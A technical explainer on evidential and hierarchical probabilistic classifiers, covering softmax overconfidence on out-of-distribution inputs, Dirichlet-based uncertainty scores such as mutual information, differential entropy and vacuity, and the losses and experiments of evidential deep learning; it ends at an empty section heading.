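# Evidential and hierarchical probabilistic models for uncertainty on out-of-distribution data

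## Softmax confidence and out-of-distribution inputs

Evidential and hierarchical probabilistic models are classifiers that attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions. An ordinary neural classifier gives one probability for each class in its training data. Models in this family give a probability distribution over those class probabilities, called a second-order distribution, which is meant to spread out when an input is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier has no comparable way to signal that an input is unfamiliar. A network trained on handwritten digits will assign a photograph of a shoe to one of the ten digits, and it may do so with high probability.

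### From logits to a confidence score

A neural classifier for K classes ends in K real numbers called logits, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first probability to 0.87, because the exponential stretches differences. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the softmax uses only the differences between logits and discards their overall level.

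Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With the first set of logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) point out in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* that minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which seeks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training set, so the network's outputs on them are a by-product of fitting the training data.

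The softmax confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs for which a trained classifier's softmax confidence is low. The confidence value itself was a poor guide. A classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually received higher confidence than that, so ranking inputs by confidence was still informative.

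The usual measure of such an ordering is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose the score is 1 minus the softmax confidence, and three familiar images score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 while three unfamiliar ones score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. The score of 0.05 is higher than one of the familiar scores, 0.20 is higher than two, and 0.40 is higher than all three. Six of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so a detector can do well even with badly inflated confidences. The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel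 warn that it is less suitable when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

The AUROC was 0.90 on the noise images that received 91% average confidence. It was 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for separating handwritten digits from printed letters. The weakest result was 0.61, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, whose style is close to newswire. These are small networks from 2016, but the method needs no extra computation or retraining, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

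### Unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. It defines the distinction by label, so a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution, because "dog" is one of the classes and the classifier ought to recognise it.

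Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data more than far-OOD inputs do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), classed data as near-OOD if they differed from the training data in what they depict, and as far-OOD if they also differed obviously in style. This distinction is harder to apply to ImageNet, because its thousand classes are so varied that little is clearly far from all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so scores on near-OOD ImageNet data are low partly because the hardest sets were labelled near-OOD.

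The label rule does not suit every use. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, count a child's chest X-ray as OOD for a model trained on adults, even if the possible diagnoses are the same. A hospital would probably agree. Whether an input counts as OOD depends on which changes matter to the task, so an AUROC means little unless the OOD dataset is named.

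A model can also be uncertain about a familiar input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap between classes, and more data would not remove it. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

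Distributional uncertainty arises when a test input is unlike the training data. For a digit classifier, a picture of a shirt causes distributional uncertainty, while a scrawl halfway between 1 and 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced the term and treats distributional uncertainty as a third kind, separate from aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the model's parameters. Hong and colleagues use a simpler classification that puts distributional and parameter uncertainty under epistemic uncertainty, because the right additional data would reduce either one.

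The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features a learner measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the learner measures one feature but can be separated when it measures a second. The uncertainty caused by the overlap is therefore irreducible only if the features are fixed.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library and benchmark, note that OOD detection is the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. However, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best possible OOD score is the density of an input under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. That ratio does not depend on labels or on the classifier's errors. They define epistemic uncertainty through the excess error, the part of the expected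 error that would vanish if the predictor had the true class probabilities. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so a high AUROC supports the narrower claim that the score rises on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why softmax can be confident in the wrong place

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and then rotated an image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. The network classified the image correctly at small angles, but as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high softmax probability. One image and one small network prove little in general, but the mechanism is clear. The ten probabilities must sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits, so a tilted stroke that matches "2" badly and every other digit even worse can produce the same output as a well-written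 2.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

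Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor a, so that the point ax travels outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a line that has left a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, logit k equals a(v_k · x) + c_k, where the vector v_k and the constant c_k no longer change. The gap between the leading class k and any other class l is

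a(v_k − v_l) · x + (c_k − c_l)

and it grows in proportion to a. The softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes), so it tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.5a, the confidence is 0.62 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 10 and 0.99995 at a = 20.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical vectors v. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only delays the rise in confidence, because the architecture causes it. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps fade, the logits approach zero and each class gets a probability near 1/K.

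The theorem needs unbounded inputs, but real images have bounded pixel values, so Hein and colleagues also tested the construction experimentally. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%. The failure therefore also occurs on valid images, although nobody would encounter these by accident. Confidence was less extreme on ordinary unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on its own test images, and its confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85.

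In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain why softmax confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as it does, citing AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures. The usual illustrations suggest it should fail, because they show two-dimensional inputs where confidence keeps rising with distance from the decision boundary. A deep image network acts more like a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of those features, or to combine them in odd ways, so the last-layer activations are smaller and fit no class well. Both effects usually bring the logits closer together.

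When softmax failed in their experiments, it was more often because the network mapped OOD images to the same last-layer activations as training images than because of runaway extrapolation. Any alternative to softmax that uses only these activations has the same problem, since inputs with identical activations get identical outputs, whether the output is a single probability vector or a second-order distribution. Changing the output layer can help only if training also changes the features it receives or if the method uses information from elsewhere in the network.

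Not every modern architecture has this unbounded growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) examines layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer to a common mean and spread. It proves that the expected output of an infinitely wide network with at least one such layer stays bounded however far the input lies from the data, while the output of comparable networks without one can grow without limit. The result is for regression with a squared-error loss. In a classifier, bounded logits would block the limit argument of Hein and colleagues, but they would not guarantee low confidence far from the data, because with two classes a logit gap of 10 is enough to give a confidence of 0.99995.

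### A distribution over class probabilities

In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) note that a two-class network may output probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two reasons. The input may lie where the classes overlap, so that both really are equally likely, or the network may have no basis for preferring either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both give heads a probability of 1/2, because averaging over the possible biases removes the information about how many there were.

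The difference between the unknown coin and the fair one matters only to someone who can decline to bet on the next toss, pass the case to a specialist or collect more data. More data would help predict tosses of the unknown coin but not the fair one.

The central claim behind evidential and hierarchical models is that a second-order distribution can keep "these classes are equally likely" apart from "I have no basis to say". For K classes the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive concentration parameter α_k per class, and its density at a vector of class probabilities p = (p_1, …, p_K) is

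Dir(p | α) = Γ(S) / (Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)) × p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

Here S = α_1 + … + α_K is the total concentration, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The gamma terms make the density integrate to 1. The probability of class k has mean m_k = α_k / S and variance m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1), so a larger S gives a sharper peak around the same mean. A softmax output gives only the mean and does not determine S.

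| Parameters (K = 3) | S | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of p_1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.24 | no basis to say |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.03 | classes equally likely |
| (98, 1, 1) | 100 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | confident in class 1 |

The first two rows have the same mean, so a softmax classifier's output could not distinguish them. When all parameters equal 1, the density is flat and all vectors of class probabilities are equally plausible. When they all equal 100, the density is concentrated almost entirely near (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Malinin and Gales want a network to produce the flat density for OOD inputs and the sharp central peak for inputs where classes overlap.

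In ordinary statistics, the concentration parameters work like counts. If the prior is a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 1), and nine labels drawn from one fixed source include seven of class 1, two of class 2 and none of class 3, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet with parameters (8, 3, 1). Their sum S rises from 3 to 12, one unit per observation. An image classifier has no such counts, because each training image typically has a single label and a new image has none. The network must therefore compute S from the input, and the training procedure must somehow get it to produce the right values.

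Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network on the petal measurements of three species of iris and tested it on a point far from all three clusters. The network returned an almost flat Dirichlet, indicating high uncertainty, while an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still assigned more probability to two of the species. This example used only one chosen point and a handful of measurements. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that evidential models were among the worst methods they compared for detecting far-OOD images.

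## A three-level probability model of a classifier's uncertainty

A network's weights are a source of uncertainty because many settings of them fit the training data about equally well, and each setting turns a new input into its own vector of class probabilities. Bayesian methods describe this uncertainty with a posterior distribution over the weights, which gives more probability to settings that explain the training labels better. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a deep network, so a common substitute is an ensemble of perhaps five or ten separately trained networks, whose predictions should agree near the training data and scatter far from it. Malinin and Gales argue that this behaviour is hard to guarantee, because a designer can influence it only indirectly, through the prior and the method of approximation. They propose a network whose output represents the scatter directly,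 which adds a level to the probability model.

### The three levels

In this model a label arises in three steps. Weights θ come from the posterior g(θ | D), where D is the training data. The network with those weights turns the input x into a second-order distribution f(p | x, θ), and a vector of class probabilities p comes from that distribution. Finally, the label comes from p, so class k has probability p_k. The overall probability of class k averages over everything unobserved:

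P(k | x, D) = ∫∫ p_k f(p | x, θ) g(θ | D) dp dθ

Each factor represents one kind of uncertainty. The class probabilities p represent aleatoric uncertainty, because the label would still be a random draw if p were known exactly. The width of f represents distributional uncertainty, and the spread of g represents uncertainty about the network's parameters. The levels also affect one another, since uncertainty about the weights makes f uncertain, which makes any estimate of the label noise less certain too. Models with several levels existed before 2018, and Malinin and Gales cite latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of the topics in documents. Extra levels are usually added to make a model more flexible, but here the purpose is to have one more quantity to measure.

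The double integral returns only K probabilities, so tracing the sources of uncertainty requires stopping before both integrals are computed. Integrating over p alone replaces each second-order distribution with its mean. This leaves an ordinary Bayesian classifier, which still shows disagreement between networks but loses the width of f. With two classes, for example, every plausible network might output a flat Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1), or every one might output a Dirichlet with parameters (50, 50), which has a sharp peak at one half. All the means are one half in both cases, so complete ignorance looks the same as strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely.

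Integrating over θ alone gives a single second-order distribution for the input, which keeps the width but not the reason for it. Suppose two equally probable networks output Dirichlets with parameters (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their densities are 2p_1 and 2(1 − p_1), which average to 1 everywhere. Two networks that both output (1, 1) would produce the same flat density, so the integrated distribution can't distinguish disagreement between the networks from a shared lack of evidence. This loss may not matter much for flagging unfamiliar inputs, because both cases are reasons for caution.

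### Three shapes for the second-order distribution

For three classes, the possible vectors p form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for a probability of one third for each. Malinin and Gales want the density on this triangle to take a different shape for each of three kinds of input. Take a classifier for the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7:

- For a neatly written 7, the density should form a sharp peak at the corner for 7.
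- For a scrawl that could equally be any of the three digits, it should form a sharp peak in the centre.
- For a photograph of a shoe, it should be flat.

If a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7 but is clearly not a 4, the distribution should peak halfway along the edge between 1 and 7. Similarly, for a flower in the region where two species overlap, the iris network of Ulmer and colleagues placed all of its density between those two species.

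These shapes are goals, and Ulmer and colleagues stress that they are idealised and that ordinary training does nothing to produce them. This is why most of the literature on evidential methods concerns loss functions. Their survey also describes a later proposal to replace the flat shape for OOD inputs with one that concentrates the density along the edges of the triangle, so that it is easier to distinguish from a broad peak.

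### One trained network in place of many

The posterior over weights still stands in the double integral, and it is the part that nobody can compute. Nearly all evidential methods remove it by putting all of its probability on a single trained setting of the weights, θ̂. The integral over θ then disappears:

P(k | x, D) ≈ ∫ p_k f(p | x, θ̂) dp

If f is a Dirichlet, the remaining integral is its mean, α_k / S, so it needs no sampling. One forward pass (one run of the input through the network) produces the K concentration parameters, from which the prediction and all the uncertainty scores can be calculated directly. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten training runs, and then ten forward passes per input.

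Malinin and Gales use the shortcut as a simplifying assumption. They expect one setting of the weights to be good enough, given suitable regularisation and enough data. The width of f then has to represent all of the epistemic uncertainty, including the part that an ensemble would measure through disagreement between its members. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that omitting the weight level leads to spurious distributional uncertainty.

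The choice of a Dirichlet for f is a second simplification. Malinin and Gales mention mixtures of Dirichlets and the logistic-normal distribution as alternatives, but prefer the Dirichlet because its integrals have exact solutions. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) objects that the distributions over class probabilities arising from deep networks rarely have a Dirichlet's shape. Once a Dirichlet's mean is fixed, a single number, S, sets its width. It cannot express, for example, that class 1 has a probability of almost exactly one half while the split of the other half between classes 2 and 3 is unknown, because changing S makes both the probability of class 1 and the split more certain or less certain together.

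### Softmax as the mean of a Dirichlet

An ordinary classifier already fits into this scheme. Set each concentration parameter to the exponential of the corresponding logit, α_k = exp(z_k). All the parameters are then positive, as a Dirichlet requires, and its mean is

α_k / S = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

which is the softmax function. Every softmax classifier can therefore double as a network that outputs a Dirichlet and reports only the mean.

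Cross-entropy training leaves the total concentration S undetermined because the loss depends only on the mean, α_k / S. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each α_k, and therefore S, by exp(c), but doesn't change the mean. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give parameters of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, with S = 11.1. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give 148, 55 and 20, with S = 223. For logits of 102, 101 and 100, S is about 3 × 10^44. A network could fit its training data equally well with any of these values, so a training objective meant to control S needs an additional term or a different form.

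In a trained network, S can carry some information even though it is undetermined. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, using a classifier for 30 spoken command words that could decline to answer when its uncertainty score was high. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of the answers it gave were correct. With the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the score, the classifier answered correctly on 88% of all recordings. With a score that depended only on the total concentration, it did so on 62%, and this figure varied far more between training runs. When the target was lowered to 99.0%, the gap almost closed, with figures of 96.5% for entropy and 95.5% for total concentration.

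The leftover S may be informative because of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Its components for the K logits sum to zero, so training pushes the logits apart without directly changing their average. If the average stays roughly constant, S is large mainly when one logit stands out from the rest, which is also when the classifier is confident. This is an unreliable way to measure evidence. When Hayta and colleagues added a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, the 62% rose to 80%. All the recordings were of words the classifier knew, so the experiment shows how well S ranks mistakes on familiar inputs and does not test OOD detection.

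### Scores computed from the concentration parameters

A detector needs a single number per input, which several formulas can compute from a Dirichlet. All of them use natural logarithms, so entropies are in nats. As before, m_k = α_k / S is the mean probability of class k.

The entropy of the mean measures total uncertainty about the label:

−(m_1 ln m_1 + … + m_K ln m_K)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. It does not depend on S, so an ordinary softmax classifier can compute it too.

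The expected entropy is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Instead of taking the entropy of the average vector, it averages the entropies of all the vectors p that the Dirichlet might produce. This requires the average of p_k ln p_k. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by p_k gives m_k times another Dirichlet density, in which α_k is larger by 1. The average of ln p_k under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_k) − ψ(S), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Combining these two facts gives

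expected entropy = the sum over k of m_k [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the expected entropy. It equals the expected amount of information about p gained from seeing the label. It is close to zero when the Dirichlet has a sharp peak, because one more label would reveal little about p. In the three-level model it measures distributional uncertainty, while the same subtraction applied to an ensemble measures disagreement between the networks. The formulas are still used. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), for example, applies all three to a language model.

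Differential entropy measures how evenly the density f is spread over the possible vectors p:

ln Γ(α_1) + … + ln Γ(α_K) − ln Γ(S) + (S − K) ψ(S) − the sum over k of (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k)

The differential entropy of the Dirichlet is largest when the Dirichlet is flat. Because it is the entropy of a density, it can be negative, and its values are meaningful only when compared between inputs.

Vacuity is K / S. In the standard form, α_k = e_k + 1 with non-negative evidence e_k, so S is at least K and vacuity lies between 0 and 1. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), a well-trained evidential model should give OOD inputs high vacuity. If α_k = exp(z_k), S can fall below K and the ratio can exceed 1. For example, logits of −2, −3 and −4 give a ratio of about 15. Hayta and colleagues therefore treat the ratio in this case as an indicator of low concentration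 rather than as vacuity in the usual sense.

The simplest alternative is S itself, which ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of vacuity. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) instead measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the predicted probability.

### A worked example with three classes

The Dirichlets with parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both predict one third for each class, so the entropy of the mean is ln 3 = 1.099 for both. Their expected entropy is a difference between two digamma values, which for whole numbers is a sum of fractions. It is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 for (1, 1, 1) and ψ(301) − ψ(101) = 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.095 for (100, 100, 100). Subtracting these from ln 3 before rounding gives mutual information of 0.265 and 0.003. Vacuity is 3/3 = 1 for the first Dirichlet and 3/300 = 0.01 for the second.

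| Parameters | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | K / S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 1 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | −4.52 | 0.01 |
| (98, 1, 1) | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.008 | −7.21 | 0.03 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.099 | 0.255 | 0.844 | −13.0 | 10 |

Mutual information, differential entropy and vacuity all distinguish the flat Dirichlet from the sharp central one, which the entropy of the mean cannot do. But they can rank other pairs differently. By mutual information and vacuity, the central peak (100, 100, 100) is more certain than the confident prediction (98, 1, 1), which has only a third of its total concentration. Differential entropy is lower for (98, 1, 1), because a peak in a corner occupies less of the triangle than a peak in the centre.

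Mutual information and vacuity are closely related, although their formulas look different. Approximating the entropy by a quadratic around the mean gives a mutual information of about (K − 1) / (2(S + 1)), which doesn't depend on the class probabilities. The approximation gives 0.0033 for (100, 100, 100), correct to two figures, and is still close for (1, 1, 1), where it gives 0.25. As long as no concentration parameter is very small, the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order.

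### Where the scores part company

Parameters below 1 do not follow this pattern. A Dirichlet with parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) puts most of its density near the corners of the triangle. It describes a source that almost always produces the same label, but does not indicate which one. Its mutual information is 0.844, three times that of the flat Dirichlet, while its differential entropy is by far the lowest in the table.

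Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the two-class version of this contrast to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of ignorance. A flat distribution over the probability of the positive class has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. A distribution that allows only the probabilities 0 and 1, with equal weight, has the maximum of 1 bit. Yet someone who holds the second distribution has substantial knowledge, because they know that the outcome is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses. Their criticism matters for OOD detection only if a network produces a distribution that splits its weight among the corners in this way. The standard form cannot do so, because every α_k is at least 1.

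It can happen with exponential outputs, and an experiment by Malinin and Gales may show the result. They trained a network with OOD examples to produce the three target shapes, and used it to separate MNIST digits from handwritten characters of other alphabets. On clean images, every score separated the two almost perfectly. They then added strong noise to the training and test images, so that the digit classes overlapped. Differential entropy still gave an AUROC of 0.998, but mutual information dropped to 0.22, far worse than guessing. The noisy digits must usually have had higher mutual information than the unfamiliar characters, as they would if the network gave the digits parameters below 1. The AUROC for an ordinary softmax classifier's entropy fell from 0.99 to 0.58 under the same noise, since overlapping classes make familiar inputs uncertain too.

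That result favours differential entropy for a network trained to output a flat distribution on OOD inputs. If training instead placed OOD density along the edges, the same score would rank OOD inputs as the most certain, so a score can only be interpreted together with the distribution shape that training targets.

Splitting the total into an aleatoric and an epistemic part raises a separate problem. The flat Dirichlet is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet its expected entropy makes up 76% of its total entropy. The share grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a flat Dirichlet has a total entropy of 6.91 and a mutual information of only 0.42, so 94% of the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric. This does not harm an AUROC, but it misleads anyone who uses the two parts to diagnose the source of the uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues show that the difficulty is general.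 If total and epistemic uncertainty start at the same maximum before any learning, and the aleatoric part is their difference, then the aleatoric part must start at zero however noisy the labels are.

Their experiments with ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. When they showed random polygons to classifiers trained on rectangles, total uncertainty rose as it should, but the increase was split between the aleatoric and epistemic parts for the ensemble, while it was nearly all epistemic for the other method.

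The choice of score can also change a benchmark result by as much as the choice of method. For methods that produce a sample of predictions, Hofman and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the formula for the score. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.90 using mutual information and 0.80 using a measure based on the most likely class, which is zero whenever all the networks agree on that class. For dropout, which varies the predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.61. In their main comparison, they evaluate each method with the score from its original paper. That score is vacuity for the method of Sensoy and colleagues, so a poor result could come from the score as well as from the network.

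## Evidential deep learning for classification

The standard form α_k = e_k + 1 comes from evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018. EDL keeps most of an ordinary classifier but replaces the final softmax with a non-negative function, such as a ReLU, and treats the K outputs as amounts of evidence for the K classes. A new loss function trains the network to produce evidence for the correct class.

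### Belief masses and evidence

Evidential deep learning takes its vocabulary from Dempster–Shafer theory, which generalises Bayesian probability by allowing belief to be assigned to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. A detective with three suspects might assign half of their belief to one suspect and the other half to the whole group, without dividing that second half among the individuals. Belief assigned to the whole group represents not knowing which suspect is guilty. Subjective logic, a formalism developed by Audun Jøsang, connects such beliefs to Dirichlet distributions.

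For K classes, an opinion in subjective logic has a belief mass b_k for each class and an uncertainty mass u for the set of all classes:

b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S

The total concentration S equals the total evidence plus K, so the K + 1 masses sum to 1. The uncertainty mass is the same quantity as vacuity.

Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. With no evidence, all belief masses are 0, the uncertainty mass is 1 and the Dirichlet is flat. Suppose after some training the belief in class 1 is 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 is uncertainty. Then S = 10 / 0.2 = 50, the evidence for class 1 is 50 × 0.8 = 40, and the concentration parameters are (41, 1, …, 1). The predicted probability of class 1 is 41/50 = 0.82. This is the belief of 0.8 plus a tenth of the uncertainty mass, because the mean of the Dirichlet divides that mass equally among the classes.

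### The training loss

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. The log loss is the cross-entropy of the Dirichlet's mean. The other two average a familiar loss over the probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. The table gives each loss for the opinion (41, 1, …, 1) when the correct class is class 1 and when it is class 2, and for an opinion with no evidence. In the formulas, y is the correct class, m_k = α_k / S, and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

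| Loss | Formula | Class 1 correct | Class 2 correct | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | ln S − ln α_y | 0.20 | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Expected cross-entropy | ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) | 0.20 | 4.48 | 2.83 |
| Expected squared error | sum over k of (t_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) | 0.04 | 1.64 | 0.98 |

All three losses penalize a confident wrong prediction more than a prediction with no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results.

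The squared error consists of an error part, (t_k − m_k)², which measures how far the mean is from the label, and a variance part, which is the variance of the Dirichlet. When class 1 is correct in the example, the error part is 0.036 and the variance part is 0.006. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error part falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class or removes evidence for the strongest wrong class. For every class, the variance part is smaller than the error part, so fitting the labels takes priority over narrowing the distribution.

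This loss can still leave misleading evidence in place. A large circular stroke is good evidence for the digit 0, but some sixes contain one too. If there are few such sixes in the training data, weakening the evidence from circles would cost more on the zeros than it would save on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They set the concentration parameter of the correct class to 1, write α̃ for the resulting vector, and add to the loss

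λ_t × KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. The weight λ_t is t/10 during the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) and 1 from then on. Increasing the weight gradually gives the network time to learn difficult images before the penalty can push their evidence to zero.

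In the ten-class example, 40 units of evidence for the correct class incur no penalty, because they leave α̃ flat. The same evidence for a wrong class incurs a penalty of 13.4, about eight times the expected squared error of 1.64. Once the penalty reaches full weight, it makes up most of the loss on confidently misclassified images.

Every term in this loss is a sum over labelled training images, so none involves OOD inputs. Sensoy and colleagues expect an unfamiliar image to contain few of the patterns that the network has learned to count as evidence, but the loss does not enforce this. For example, the letter O has the same circular stroke as a zero, so a network trained on digits could count that stroke as evidence for a zero.

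Hein and colleagues' argument implies that each raw output of a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a straight line away from the data. If all the outputs end up negative, the evidence is zero, as it should be, but if even one keeps growing, vacuity tends to 0. The loss does not determine which happens in a given direction.

### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, which contains images of letters. They compared EDL with an ordinary softmax network, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian neural networks. In a second experiment, they trained a larger LeNet on five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and tested it on the other five (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). This is a near-OOD test, since cars resemble trucks and cats resemble dogs.

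EDL lost almost no accuracy on familiar images. It classified 99.3% of the MNIST test digits correctly, against 99.4% for softmax, and 83% of the images from the five CIFAR-10 training classes, against 76% for softmax and 84% for the best competitors. The paper reported the OOD results as plots of the distribution of predictive entropy, without an AUROC or other summary number. In both experiments, EDL's entropies on the unfamiliar images were closer to the maximum than those of any other method.

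These plots are weaker evidence than they look because they show only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would have done just as well. A separate plot partly addresses this objection by showing that accuracy on familiar test images rose to 100% as Sensoy and colleagues discarded the more uncertain predictions. To compare the methods fairly, they used the entropy of the mean for all of them, so the OOD experiments did not test vacuity.

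They also tested adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause mistakes. EDL assigned high uncertainty to its wrong predictions on these images. Dropout was more accurate on adversarial digits but remained confident when it was wrong.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to EDL. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax confidence had an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) of 0.981, and EDL had 0.922. Like the AUROC, the AUPR is 1 for a perfect detector, but its value for guessing depends on the proportion of familiar inputs in the test. Softmax confidence was also better at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images at all five levels of corruption, with an AUPR of 0.75 against EDL's 0.70 at the strongest.

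### Uncertainty that follows the error rate

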